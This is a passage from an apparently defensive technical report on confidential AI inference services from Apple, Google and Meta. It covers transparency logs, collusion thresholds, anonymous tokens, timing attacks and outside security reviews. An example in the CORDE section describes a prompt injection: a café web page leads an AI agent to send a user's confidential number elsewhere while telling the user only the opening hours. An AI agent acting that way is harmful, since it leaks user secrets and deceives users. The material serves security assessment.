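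A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose two more releases bring the log to six entries. The new root is R6 = H(R4, h56), where h56 = H(h5, h6). The operator supplies h56, and anyone who kept R4 can calculate R6 themselves. If someone has altered the second release since then, the result won't match the new root.

#### Split views and witnesses

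Neither proof shows that everyone sees the same log. A dishonest operator could create a split view by keeping one version for researchers and another for a victim's client, with the altered build only in the second. Each version would pass both checks. The operator could also carry out a rollback by showing someone an old but genuine version. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, explain that detecting either attack in an ordinary log requires people other than the operator, such as readers who compare what they see or independent witnesses.

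A witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. This check requires no knowledge of the software. The client requires a minimum number of witness signatures on each root.

How many witnesses would have to be corrupt for a split view to succeed? Suppose there are *n* witnesses and that clients and researchers both require *q* signatures. Two versions of the log need 2*q* signatures between them. Honest witnesses sign only one version and corrupt ones may sign both, so *c* corrupt witnesses make at most *n* + *c* signatures possible. The attack therefore needs:

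*c* ≥ 2*q* − *n*

If clients require signatures from four of five witnesses, the operator needs at least three corrupt witnesses to get two conflicting versions signed. If clients require only three signatures, one corrupt witness is enough. If they require two, the operator can show each version to different honest witnesses without corrupting any. However, requiring four of five signatures means that only one witness can be offline at a time.

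Some logs use a TEE instead of witnesses. Trusted code inside the TEE keeps the log's latest state, so the operator cannot rewrite or roll back the log. This is simpler to run, but the log then depends on the same kind of hardware protection as the prompts. An administrator who can exploit a processor flaw might be able to compromise both.

#### Reproducible builds

A hash identifies a binary, which is hard to read, so most reviewers would rather read source code. But then they need to know that the published source produced the binary. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. An outsider can then rebuild the software and compare hashes.

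Sigsum, a transparency log project, describes this using the Claimant Model. The publisher claims that the binary with a given hash came from a reproducible build, and that its source and build information are in a named place. Independent rebuilders can verify both parts, and there is no official arbiter.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) gives Intel's TDX modules as an example of open-source code with extensive documentation and reproducible builds, but warns that the quality of such measures varies considerably. A reproducible build also proves only that the binary matches the source, so a leak in the source will appear in every rebuild.

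### What insiders at the example service would have to sign

Suppose the example service adopts all of this. The model company publishes its source code and binaries, and its builds are reproducible. A separate company runs the log, with five witnesses, and the client requires four signatures. The author, two reviewers and release manager from the earlier count want the service to run a build that copies prompts.

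| False statement | Who signs it | Who could refute it | How the insiders might avoid signing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This binary comes from the published source | The release manager | Anyone who rebuilds the source | Put the leak in the published source |
| This software sends prompts to nobody except the user | The release manager | Researchers who read the source or test the binary | Run the altered build under an honest build's measurement |
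| Everyone sees this version of the log | The log operator and at least three witnesses | Anyone who obtains both versions | Enter the altered build in the public log |
| This machine is running the approved software | The processor, using a key the CPU vendor certified | Rarely anyone outside, though a list of endorsed chips would expose an unknown one | Read the memory of a machine that really is running the approved software |

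The insiders can avoid some of these statements only by making another. If they put the leak in the published source, the first statement becomes true, but the second is still false and anyone can read the evidence. To hide the release from researchers, they also need the log operator and three witnesses.

The design does not help against the attacks in the last row. An unpatched host flaw, an interposer or a false certificate from the CPU vendor can each give altered software the measurement of the approved version. The client finds that measurement in the log and sends the prompt. Reading memory is worse, because the machine is running the approved software and nobody has made a false statement about it. The log forces attackers to publish a record of their attack only if the attack changes the software and the hardware measures the altered software correctly.

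Even with the log, the threshold after the patch is therefore still two people, a technician and an administrator. The log makes the altered release much riskier for the four people who attempt it, but it should not count as protection against hardware attacks.

A lone release manager, or a thief with the release manager's key, might also log a build that nobody reviewed. Outsiders would see the new entry but could not tell whether the company had approved it. Google TrustFabric notes that one verifier is enough to recognise a hash that is not the manufacturer's, but that verifier has to be the manufacturer. The model company should have someone outside the release team compare every log entry with the company's approval records.

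The company should also log client releases, since the release team builds the client too and could issue a version that ignores the log. Researchers or the phone's operating system should check these releases, because a client cannot be relied on to reveal that it has been altered.

### What Apple and Google have in place

Apple's original service comes closest to the full mechanism, because the user's device refuses unlogged software and nobody can remove a release from the log without detection. Apple promises to publish each production binary within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available, if sooner. It publishes source code for only some components, such as attestation and logging. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers list releases, check the log's consistency, download the binaries and start a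 release on a Mac. A consistency check on a researcher's copy would not reveal a split view, so an assessor should ask Apple who outside the company compares or signs the log's roots.

For the service on Google Cloud, Apple has added an append-only ledger of every machine in the fleet. Someone who slips in an altered machine has to list it or leave it out, and a client that checked the ledger could refuse an unlisted machine. But the announcement does not explain who may read the ledger or whether the user's device checks it. Outsiders also cannot tell from an entry whether someone has fitted an interposer, because detecting one takes a physical inspection. In its own data centres, Apple has an unaffiliated observer monitor the checks on new machines, and Apple has commissioned an independent audit of the provisioning system.

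Google's Private AI Compute publishes digests (hashes) of its server binaries before the servers handle traffic. According to Anderson and colleagues, the system aims to maximise the falsifiability of Google's claims. The digests help because an auditor who later receives a binary can confirm that Google had committed to it. But without the binary, an outsider learns only that something has changed.

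The bigger weakness is that the user's phone relies on Borg Prime instead of enforcing the ledger itself. If insiders made Borg Prime issue a false token to an altered server, they would not have to publish that server's digest.

Anderson and colleagues also examined T-Log, Google's transparency log for the service. They found several gaps in the procedure for checking it, besides the auditors' need for internal access. The demonstration data did not enforce the requirement that entries appear in Rekor, a separate log, so auditors presumably had to check this by hand. The instructions did not explain how to validate the signing keys, so the procedure would have accepted signatures made with a malicious key. It was also unclear whether some binaries depended on configuration files that affected security but were not in the log.

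Google described the procedure as still in development. It promised to let experts inspect attestation evidence from both client and server and confirm that the evidence included only binaries endorsed for this purpose. That would address the false token directly if the experts see evidence from ordinary traffic and not only from machines Google selects.

| Service | What decides whether the software is acceptable | What outsiders can inspect | Status |
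|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on its own processors | The user's device, using the public log | All production binaries and some source code | Live |
| Apple, on Google Cloud | The user's device, which accepts only software Apple has approved | Apple has promised binaries, tools and access to live machines in research mode | Live since June 2026; Apple planned to complete the protections over the summer |
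| Google's Private AI Compute | Borg Prime, using internal values | Published digests | Live; in November 2025, outside inspection of attestation evidence was still a plan |

Apple does not appear to have announced since June that all the protections are in place on Google Cloud. Until it publishes the promised security guide and research details, an assessor should treat the service's binaries and research access as commitments. The assessor should also ask Google for an up-to-date answer, since the published documents are from November 2025.

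### Recording what leaves the protected machine

Users can learn from a software log which program handles their data, but some legitimate programs have to send data elsewhere. For example, an AI agent's web search terms reveal something about the prompt. Operators may also need information to investigate misuse or failures.

Shiina and colleagues, who work at the company Acompany, propose a rule they call "Confine or Declare". User data stays inside the TEE by default. Before any of it leaves, the service must record exactly what it will send, to whom and why, in a log that the user can read. Their system, CORDE, works like this:

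1. The inference software and the log run in separate TEEs. The client checks the measurement of the inference software, which also reports the measurement and public key of the log it uses.
2. When data has to leave, the inference software submits a declaration to the log.
3. The log stores the declaration, gives it the next number in that user's sequence and confirms.
4. Only then does the inference software send the data.
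5. When the user asks for their records, the client sends a fresh random number. The log signs it together with the latest sequence number.
6. The client verifies that it has every record from 1 up to that number and that each has a valid signature.

The log's public key lets the client confirm that the log it reads is the one the inference software writes to. This prevents a split view, in which the operator runs two copies of the same log software, sends declarations to one and shows users the other. Attestation alone would not catch this, because both copies would pass. The log also holds the key to users' stored conversations and releases it only to approved inference software that uses the same log.

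**Example – A secret sent to a café's website**

A user gives an AI agent a confidential reference number and asks the agent not to share it. Later, the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hostile instruction to send the number to another address without mentioning it. The agent sends the number and tells the user only the opening hours.

CORDE does not stop the leak, but the user finds the number in the declaration and reports the problem without revealing the number. A second agent, inside the TEE, reads the conversation and identifies the web page as the cause. Its report to the operator omits the number and has its own declaration.

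#### The assumption about the operator

CORDE's security depends on Shiina and colleagues' assumption that the operator will try to read private data if users would see no evidence or error, but won't do anything that leaves a record for later scrutiny. For example, an operator could declare data in an encrypted form that only it can read. They assume it won't, because the record would remain even if users did not recognise the trick.

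This is reasonable for a company that sells privacy. But the threat, like a fall in the share price, matters less to a single employee or to an operator under a court order. A declaration addressed to the operator doesn't show which employee read the data, so the company would need its own access records to find out.

A second difficulty is that users cannot tell whether a log was lost by accident or deliberately. CORDE guarantees that a reader never mistakes an incomplete record for a complete one, but it cannot guarantee that the record will be available. If too many of the log's servers crash, the system must start a new log with a new key, and users who ask for the old records get an error. Shiina and colleagues make the operator responsible for keeping the records available. An independent copy would be better evidence, and they suggest copies for each user as a future extension.

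The design depends on trusting the TEEs and their vendors, and it does not cover side-channel attacks. It also needs a trustworthy way to publish the approved measurements and the log's key. The researchers suggest a separate transparency log like Apple's for this. An insider who wanted to avoid declarations would have to alter the inference software or attack the hardware, so the choices in the example service's table still apply.

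#### How it performed

The researchers ran CORDE on Microsoft Azure with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. They used 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly call simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify.

| Measure | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
| External calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
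| Tasks completed successfully | 13.28% | 13.28% |

Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds. Together they added only 0.44% to the running time, mainly because the model was slow, and the percentage would be higher with a faster one. The low success rate matters less because the agent made the same calls and gave the same answers in both runs. The log handled about 877 declarations a second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once.

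All 13,402 external calls that the receiving servers observed matched a declaration. When the researchers deliberately made the log fail, the data stayed inside. Their client also rejected altered, missing and replayed records. They acknowledge that these tests are not a formal proof. They tested the software's behaviour and did not attack the processors.

### Objections to relying on public claims

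#### A log detects attacks but does not prevent them

*What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) describes a properly implemented log as a "reliable issue detection mechanism" that lets users spot inconsistencies and respond, but the attacker may have the prompts by then. Under Apple's 90-day limit, a harmful release could run for nearly three months before outsiders received the binary.

People who expect to be caught are less likely to try to collude. In the deterrence model used to put a price on collusion, raising the chance of detection did more to deter it than adding another participant. The risk of detection will be less of a deterrent to an attacker who has been promised protection from prosecution.

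A designer can go further by making the client wait before it accepts a release. Trillian's text distinguishes "Trust But Verify", where the believer acts first and someone checks later, from "Verify Before Use", where the believer waits for the check. For example, a client could refuse any release until 14 days after its binary and source became public. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, which insiders would try to use, so it should require its own approval and log entry.

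#### A hash is not readable source

Publishing binaries partly addresses this objection, because specialists can analyse them, though slowly. Reproducible builds address more of it, but only if the company is willing to publish its source.

A company that wants to keep its code secret could give it to an outside rebuilder under a confidentiality agreement. This helps most if the client accepts only releases the rebuilder has signed. Insiders who logged a binary that did not match the source would then need an accomplice at the rebuilder, so that attack would take five people at two employers instead of four at one. If the rebuilder only writes an annual report, the attack still takes four people.

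#### A deliberate bug looks like an accident

Insiders could publish everything and hide the leak in an ordinary-looking mistake. A recent flaw in Apple's service suggests how useful such a mistake might be to an attacker. The security company Sentry reported in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) that its researcher had found an error in how the software handled file paths. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, writes that the error allowed an attacker to write files with the highest system privileges and redirect telemetry, the technical data that servers report about themselves. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the error, but someone who had could have given the same explanation as an honest programmer.

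The Claimant Model helps here because it is concerned with whether a claim is false, not why. "This software sends prompts to nobody except the user" is equally false whether the cause is malice or carelessness, and the operator should withdraw the release in either case. Designers should therefore write claims about what the software does, not what its developers intended.

Public claims are less useful for punishing the person responsible. The log preserves the exact software and the date, and the company's code records show who wrote and approved the change, but neither shows intent. Repeated mistakes by the same people in code that handles prompts would at least justify an investigation.

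#### Nobody may look

Publishing software does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. Apple pays for findings, and SecurityWeek reported rewards of $50,000 to $1 million when the research programme opened. The $150,000 award shows that at least one outsider looked closely enough to find a serious flaw, but not that anyone has examined every release.

The insiders do not know who will look, and one careful reader is enough to expose them, but an assessor shouldn't rely on an unknown volunteer. For each claim the service makes, the operator should be able to say who outside the company checks it, how soon after each release they check, and where they publish the result. A rebuilder can automate most of the checking for the claim about source code. Looking for leaks takes skilled people, and the operator will probably have to pay them.

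CORDE's records are harder to monitor because only the affected user can read them, except for records addressed to the operator, which the operator can also read. Few people will go through a list of every search their assistant has made. The client could help by fetching the records automatically and warning the user about any declaration addressed to the operator or to an unfamiliar recipient.

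## Preventing an attack on one chosen user

An insider who wants one journalist's prompts has good reasons not to attack the whole service. Reading everybody's prompts would mean compromising many machines, and each one adds records an investigator could find and colleagues who might notice. A targeted attack might take only one machine, and outside researchers would have little to discover because everyone else would still be using uncompromised servers.

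Non-targetability means that an attacker cannot attack one chosen user without attacking the service broadly. Apple made it a core requirement of Private Cloud Compute, even against attackers who tamper with machines in the supply chain or get into a data centre. *PCC* (2024), a review of the design by the security company Trail of Bits, described the idea as new to machine learning and noted that it also reduces the harm from hardware leaks. Google and Meta now promise non-targetability too.

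The requirement has designers assume that an attacker will compromise some machines and limit what the attacker gains. Apple contrasts this with a conventional service, where every server holds credentials for the whole user database. An attacker who compromises one of those servers can expose any user's data, even if that user has never connected to it.

### Separating the user from the request

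The first protection is a relay, run by another company, that hides the user's network (IP) address from the service. A service that received prompts directly could often use that address to work out who had sent them. Apple and Meta use a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. As Cloudflare explains, the client encrypts its request with the public key of a gateway server and sends it to the relay, which forwards it. The relay receives the user's address but cannot read the request, and the gateway receives only the relay's address. Google uses a different protocol for the same purpose.

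The client should not get the gateway's key from the service operator. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025), a review for Meta, found that Meta was supplying this key itself, which could have let it break non-targetability. Meta could have given one user a unique key, then identified that user's requests by the key used to encrypt them. Meta fixed the problem, and its clients now get the key from Fastly, a content delivery company.

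The operator still has to keep out unauthorized users and limit each person's use, but an ordinary login would reveal the identity that the relay hides. The services therefore use anonymous credentials, tokens that prove a user is entitled to the service without identifying them. IETF's *Privacy Pass Authentication* (2023), a draft standard for such tokens, requires that whoever accepts a token cannot link it to the occasion when the client obtained it.

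Apple and Google do this with blind RSA signatures. In simplified form, the issuer has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a secret number *d*, and all results are remainders after division by *N*:

1. The client picks a random token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *r*^*e*.
2. The issuer checks that the user is entitled to the service and raises what it received to the power *d*. This gives *m*^*d* × *r*.
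3. The client divides by *r*, which leaves *m*^*d*, a valid signature on *m*.

The issuer knows who asked for a signature but never sees *m*, because *r* disguises it. When the client later presents *m* and the signature, the service can check them but cannot match them to the earlier request.

The third protection is that the load balancer chooses machines without receiving information that identifies the user. Apple's load balancer returns a small group of machines that are probably free, and the user's device encrypts the request for those machines alone. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) describes a load balancer that also chooses the TEE without any information about the user.

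#### How Apple's tokens behaved in tests

Apple issues tokens in two stages. A device first obtains a long-lived token and then exchanges it, through the relay, for a batch of one-time tokens. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, altered these tokens on their own devices to see what Apple's servers would accept. They found that:

- the machine that processes a prompt can link the one-time token to the long-lived one, and so tell which requests belong together;
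- the servers accepted the same one-time token between two and five times; and
- the servers did not check the signature on the long-lived token, or whether the one-time token came from it.

The last two mainly weaken Apple's defences against people who overuse the service. The first affects privacy, because someone who compromised a machine could tell which of its requests came from the same device, though the tokens would not reveal who owned that device. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

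### Which two parties could identify a user

The relay operator knows which address sent something and when. The service operator knows when each request arrived. If they pool their records, they can work out who sent which request.

| Service | Who runs the relay | Who would have to pool records |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | A third party that Apple's announcement does not name | Apple and the relay operator |
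| Google's Private AI Compute | Cloudflare and Fastly | Google and whichever of the two carried the request |
| Meta's Private Processing | Fastly | Meta and Fastly |

To read the prompt as well, they would still need one of the attacks described in earlier sections.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that the relay protects users even if all of Google tries to identify them, but not if Google works with Cloudflare or Fastly. They gave this finding their lowest rating, "Informational", because collusion would breach a contract, damage both companies' reputations and be technically difficult. They thought collusion was most likely to come about through a court order, and expected Google's plans for outside inspection of its server software to make even court-ordered collusion detectable.

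The rating is reasonable for collusion between the two companies themselves. But one employee at each could pool the same records, and the contract would do little to deter them. Inspecting Google's server software would not reveal that someone at the relay had copied a list of addresses and times.

Bakos Lang and colleagues similarly judged attacks on chosen users of Meta's system infeasible as long as Meta does not collude with a third party such as Fastly. Fastly both runs the relay and supplies the gateway's key, but this does not reduce the number of companies that would have to collude, since Meta and Fastly could already identify users by pooling their records.

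Apple says non-targetability remains a core requirement for its service on Google Cloud. Apple does not say in its announcement whether it or Google runs the load balancer there, so an assessor should ask.

### How often a user meets a compromised machine

With random routing, a user's requests can still reach compromised machines. How often this happens depends on how many machines are compromised and how many requests the user sends.

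**Example – Ten compromised machines**

A service has 10,000 machines, and an attacker has compromised ten. For each request, the load balancer picks three machines at random, and any of the three could decrypt it. The chance that all three are honest is:

(9,990/10,000) × (9,989/9,999) × (9,988/9,998) ≈ 0.997

Each request therefore has about a 0.3% chance of being exposed. For a user who sends 1,000 requests, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.997^1,000, or about 95%. On average, three of the 1,000 are exposed.

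The figures are invented, but 1,000 requests is not extreme. Dittmar and colleagues found that one long-lived token allowed about that many requests in a day, although most people would take much longer to send them.

The result also depends on how many machines could have received the request. Apple tells its load balancer which model a request needs, so only the machines that run that model count. If there are 1,000 of them and they include all ten compromised ones, 100 requests are enough:

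| Requests sent | Chance of exposure, 10 of 10,000 machines compromised | Chance of exposure, 10 of 1,000 machines compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 100 | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |

These figures count a request as exposed if any compromised machine could decrypt it. If the request went to a different machine, the attacker would also need an accomplice to copy the encrypted traffic. Counting only the machine that handles each request lowers the 95% figure for 1,000 requests among 10,000 machines to about 63%.

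Non-targetability therefore stops an attacker from choosing whose prompts to read, but a regular user should still expect the attacker to read a few of theirs. The attacker cannot choose which ones, and three prompts out of 1,000 may contain nothing of interest.

### What changes when the attacker controls routing

An attacker who can recognise the target's requests and control the load balancer can make it include a compromised machine whenever the target's device requests machines. This raises the chance of exposure from 0.3% to nearly 100% for every request, and the attacker needs only one compromised machine.

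According to Apple, an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer by network address. Apple also says the load balancer's choices are "statistically auditable", so someone could detect a bias. Its announcement does not say who performs the audit or what records they use.

Suppose the service in the example receives a million requests a day. Each machine should appear in about 300 of the load balancer's answers, and that number would usually vary by about 17 by chance. If the attacker steers one target's 20 requests to the same machine, that machine's total rises to about 320, which nobody looking at figures for the whole service would notice. But the target's own device would have been assigned the same machine 20 times in a row, which is practically impossible by chance.

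The audit should therefore use records kept on users' devices, and users or researchers should be able to run it without the operator's help. An attacker with ten compromised machines could rotate them to make the pattern harder to detect. Auditors also need to know how an honest load balancer would choose machines, since Apple's favours free ones. A designer could avoid some of these problems by letting the client choose at random from a public list, but the client would sometimes pick a busy machine and have to wait.

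#### The effect on the example service

Suppose the example service adopts anonymous credentials and hides users' identities from its load balancer. An attacker who wants a chosen user's prompts then usually needs someone at the relay company to point out that user's connections:

| Attack | People needed to read some users' prompts | People needed to read a chosen user's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched flaw on the host | 1 | 2 |
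| Physical extraction | 2 | 3 |
| Forged certificate and diverted traffic | 3 | 4 |
| Altered release | 4 | 4, if the release team also alters the client |

The threshold for attacking a chosen user is two insiders before the patch and three afterwards, and in both cases the group must include people at two companies. This is an improvement, because most of the earlier ways of dividing trust did not change the threshold. The altered release is the exception, because the release team could also make the client mark the target's requests before they reach the relay. This is another reason to log client releases.

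### Identifying a user by timing

A relay hides the user's address but not when a request arrives, so the timing attack on Google's service mentioned earlier is possible. Before each new prompt, the phone authenticates itself in a four-step handshake, and each step narrows the period in which the prompt could arrive. If nobody else is using the service at that moment, Google can tell whose prompt it is.

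The size of a request can also help identify a user. Google does not pad requests to a standard length, so an observer can infer the length of the text from the length of the ciphertext. Anderson and colleagues point out that someone who regularly uploads large documents, or always sends two requests together, may be recognisable over time.

Anderson and colleagues rated the timing problem an overall medium risk with low exploitability, but still called timing attacks the most prominent privacy risk in the system. Google replied that the risk was theoretical and that prompts were difficult to match to users because so many people used the service at once. Anderson and colleagues understood that Google was developing a mitigation.

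Google's protection against this attack depends on how many phones authenticate at about the same time. An insider who guesses has a one in 1,000 chance of being right if 1,000 phones authenticate within the relevant few seconds, but a one in two chance if only two do. An assessor should therefore ask Google about traffic in the quietest hour in the smallest region, not the daily average. Google's claim that it makes singling out a user's data "computationally infeasible" is too strong, because comparing two lists of times takes very little computation.

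A designer has several ways to weaken the link:

- **Obtain tokens in advance.** Apple's devices collect one-time tokens in batches, so the time when a device obtains a token says little about when it will use it. Google describes its tokens as cacheable, but Anderson and colleagues report that the phone still contacts the authentication server for each new prompt.
- **Pad requests.** Anderson and colleagues recommend considering this for especially sensitive uses. It hides the length of the text but uses more bandwidth.
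- **Add random delays.** *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes a research design that does this to resist timing analysis. Users would have to wait longer for answers, and the design does not hide the data from the machines that process it, so a service would still need TEEs.

### Identifying a user by what they write

Relays and tokens cannot hide a user's identity if the prompt reveals it. For example, people ask for help with job applications, medical letters and emails that end with their name. Anderson and colleagues regard this as unavoidable.

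Some services add identifying details of their own. When Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries, the app included the sender's display name with each message it sent. Anyone who could read the batch would learn who was in the conversation as well as what they said.

This gives a patient attacker a way round the relay. A technician and an administrator at the example service's cloud operator could compromise a few machines, collect whatever prompts arrived and search them for the journalist's name. They would not need anyone at the relay company, so the number of people needed falls from three back to two. They might find nothing on a given day, but their chances would improve the longer they went undetected.

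Where the task allows it, the client can make this search harder by replacing names with labels such as "Person A" before sending the text and restoring the names when the answer arrives. A summary of a group chat would probably lose little. The labels would not disguise a message that mentions the journalist's employer, street or latest article.

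## Testing the claims

An operator can word a claim precisely, sign it and log it without anyone ever testing it. Security companies and accountants have published reviews of several confidential inference services, but what each review can show varies a great deal. An assessor should ask four questions about every claim and every test of it:

1. What would show it false? The answer should be an observation, such as a machine running software that is not in the log.
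2. Who can look? It may be anyone with a computer, a contractor under a confidentiality agreement, or only the operator's own staff.
3. Does the sample represent every machine? A reviewer usually sees one release or a few servers, but the promise covers the whole service.
4. Can the operator prepare for the test? An operator that knows the date and the machine can make sure that this machine is in order.

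Software and hardware differ most on the third question. If clients refuse any machine whose measurement is not in the log, and the hardware measures correctly, a researcher who examines one logged release has examined the software on every machine that reports that release's measurement. But a technician who inspects the memory slots in one server learns nothing about the slots in other servers.

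**Example – Opening 100 servers**

An operator has 10,000 servers, and insiders have fitted interposers to ten of them. An inspector opens 100 servers chosen at random.

Each altered server has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the inspector has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of missing all ten. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector would have to open about 2,600 servers. If the operator chooses the sample, or the insiders hear about the visit in time to remove the interposers, the inspector may find nothing even with a much larger sample.

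### Software that outsiders can test

Apple's original service gives outsiders the most material for testing. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that Apple opened its Virtual Research Environment to all security researchers in October 2024. The environment starts a genuine release of the server software in a virtual machine.

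Sentry's researcher used this environment to find CVE-2026-20685, the flaw that earned the $150,000 award. The flaw was in darwin-init, the first program to run on a server after the core of the operating system loads. Darwin-init runs with the highest privileges, and it downloads and unpacks the code and data that make up the rest of the system before the services that protect a running server have started.

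Apple's published source code helped the researcher see what was wrong. The program unpacked some kinds of archive without checking where the file names inside them pointed, so an archive could place files outside the intended folder. The function for validating the bundles' configuration was empty. A checksum could have exposed an altered bundle, but it was optional, and an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

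The researcher redirected telemetry that included data about inference by placing files this way during start-up. An attacker would need to control the configuration the server receives. Probably only a small number of insiders, or someone who has broken into the systems they use, could do that.

This test does well on all four questions. The researcher could show an actual failure and did not need an invitation from Apple. The software was a genuine PCC release that Apple had already published, so Apple could not alter it for the test. The main limit is that the test ran in a virtual machine, so it provides no evidence about the hardware in Apple's data centres.

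Closed components are harder to test. Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce Apple's builds and that the binaries lack symbols, the names that help an analyst work out what each part of a program does. The researcher found this error in a component whose source code Apple had published. A similar error in a closed component might have taken much longer to find.

### Reviews by invitation

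Google, Meta and AWS have each let a security company examine material that the public cannot see. These reviewers could examine more than an outsider who has only a published binary, but nobody else can repeat their work without the operator's permission.

#### Google's Private AI Compute

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on NCC Group's 2025 review of Google's service. According to Anderson and colleagues, 21 of those days went to the architecture, 64 to selected components and 15 to the public report. The review excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps that send the prompt.

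They reported 11 issues and rated three medium, four low and four informational. Two of the medium issues could let an attacker exhaust the memory of a client or server. The third was the timing attack that could identify a user. The low-rated issues included weak checks on the keys that Android phones use to prove they are genuine. Google said it was working on the findings, but the published table lists all 11 as "Reported", so readers cannot tell which ones it has fixed.

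The consultants concluded that Google's procedures stop a lone insider, but their list of reviewed components does not include Borg Prime or Keystore. An assessor should therefore treat the conclusion as a judgement about the design and ask Google for evidence that staff follow the procedures.

**Example – A demonstration by screen share**

Google told the consultants that its programs did not save a copy of their memory when they crashed. The consultants did not have the internal permissions to check this directly. Google shared a screen, crashed three programs and showed that no copy appeared.

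The claim was testable because a saved copy would have disproved it. But Google chose what to show and ran the tools, and the consultants say they had to trust those tools. They also could not confirm Google's statement that only these three programs handle raw user data. A stronger test would let the reviewer choose the server and the moment of the crash, and then search the storage directly.

The review of outgoing connections had similar limits. Google gave the consultants lists of the services that its programs may contact, taken from the live system on 20 June 2025. They looked at more than 370 entries in what they call a "light-touch review". Some links to descriptions of the services led nowhere, and others returned several results, so the consultants had to pick the most likely one. They recommended that Google test the running system to confirm that its controls work as designed.

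A review of a different Google product, Confidential Space, shows that this is possible. In spring 2025, NCC Group mainly tested the running system in a production environment, though with some unreleased features switched on.

#### Meta's Private Processing

Meta commissioned two reviews of its WhatsApp service in the first half of 2025, and both reviewing companies published reports that August. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the Trail of Bits review. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it, assuming that the attackers were Meta insiders with physical access. Unlike the team at Google, they had full access to the source code and to deployed machines, and they ran the protected VMs under hypervisors they had modified to misbehave.

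Trail of Bits found 28 issues in WhatsApp's Private Inference, eight of them high severity. Meta fully resolved 16, including six of the high-severity ones, and partly resolved four. It left eight open, all low or informational. The table lists four of the 28 issues that an insider could have used, as Trail of Bits explains in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

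| Flaw | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after the hardware had measured it | Make an approved server load malicious code | Reject unsafe characters and dangerous settings |
| The measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware | Add a false device that could read the protected memory | Verify the tables at start-up, so that tampering changes the measurement |
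| The client believed the firmware version stated in the report | Pass off a vulnerable machine as an updated one | Check the version in AMD's certificate |
| The report contained no fresh challenge | Reuse a report and a stolen connection key indefinitely | Include a random number from the client |

In the first two cases, the client would have seen a genuine report with the approved measurement. The collusion threshold may have been one administrator who controlled the host, even if the hardware was flawless and the release team honest. Meta fixed both flaws before launch. The other operators' servers could contain similar flaws, so an assessor should ask whether anyone has tested those servers with a hostile hypervisor.

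The last fix, a random number from the client, prevents someone from replaying an old report. But Sardar and colleagues later listed Meta's service among the designs that would let an attacker relay a fresh one, so this resolved finding may need another look. Trail of Bits recommends a stronger method, which ties the report to a value derived from the whole opening exchange. Bakos Lang and colleagues, who also read Meta's code in 2025, describe a report that includes a hash of the server's public key. If the live service still works that way, a relay attacker would also need to steal the matching private key.

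NCC Group's review of the same service, by Bakos Lang and colleagues, took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and left one for planned work. Both teams reported that the client did not properly check the firmware version. NCC Group also found that the hypervisor could give a protected VM extra network connections, through which private data could leave, and that an attacker could keep using an old server image with known flaws. Two experienced teams reviewed the service in the same months and produced different lists of findings, so a single review that finds nothing serious is weak evidence that a service is secure.

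The reviews leave several gaps:

- **Physical attacks.** Hess and colleagues did not attempt any. Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log includes device identifiers. Within weeks, other researchers began publishing the memory-bus attacks, which identifiers do not stop if a technician opens one of Meta's own servers.
- **GPUs.** The servers that ran the models did not verify NVIDIA's attestation when Hess and colleagues examined them. They recommended another review once Meta had finished that part of the system.
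- **Outside companies.** NCC Group did not examine how Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA manage their keys and staff.
- **Later changes.** Meta was still developing the service, so the code that went live may differ from the code that the reviewers read.

Public testing could help with the last of these. Meta planned to release the images of its protected VMs, but outsiders could not rebuild them from public source code. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta publish as much source code as possible, provide tools for running the images on ordinary cloud machines, and commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it. If Meta had to hold back an image, for example because it contained an unannounced security fix, an outside reviewer should examine the changes and publish the result.

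#### Operator access at AWS

In late 2022, AWS asked NCC Group to review the Nitro System, on which Nitro Enclaves depend. According to NCC Group, the published review examined the system's architectural design and focused on specific claims about its interfaces. One claim was that no employee of the cloud provider has a way to log in to the underlying host. Others concerned access to customers' data through administrative tools or from storage.

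AWS told customers that the report had "affirmed our claims". NCC Group concluded only that, "as a matter of design", it found no gaps that would compromise those claims. This does not show that every production server follows the design. An unauthorised login would disprove the claim, but customers cannot observe one. The report is also more than three years old.

A later review's claim about Amazon EKS, a service that manages groups of containers for customers, is easier to test. AWS says that if customers switch on an audit log, they can see everything its staff do through the service's main control interface. A customer can therefore look for staff activity at any time without warning AWS. AWS produces the log, so an insider who could suppress entries would escape notice. But a customer could at least ask AWS support to carry out an agreed action and check that it appears in the log.

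### What an auditor can say about staff and factories

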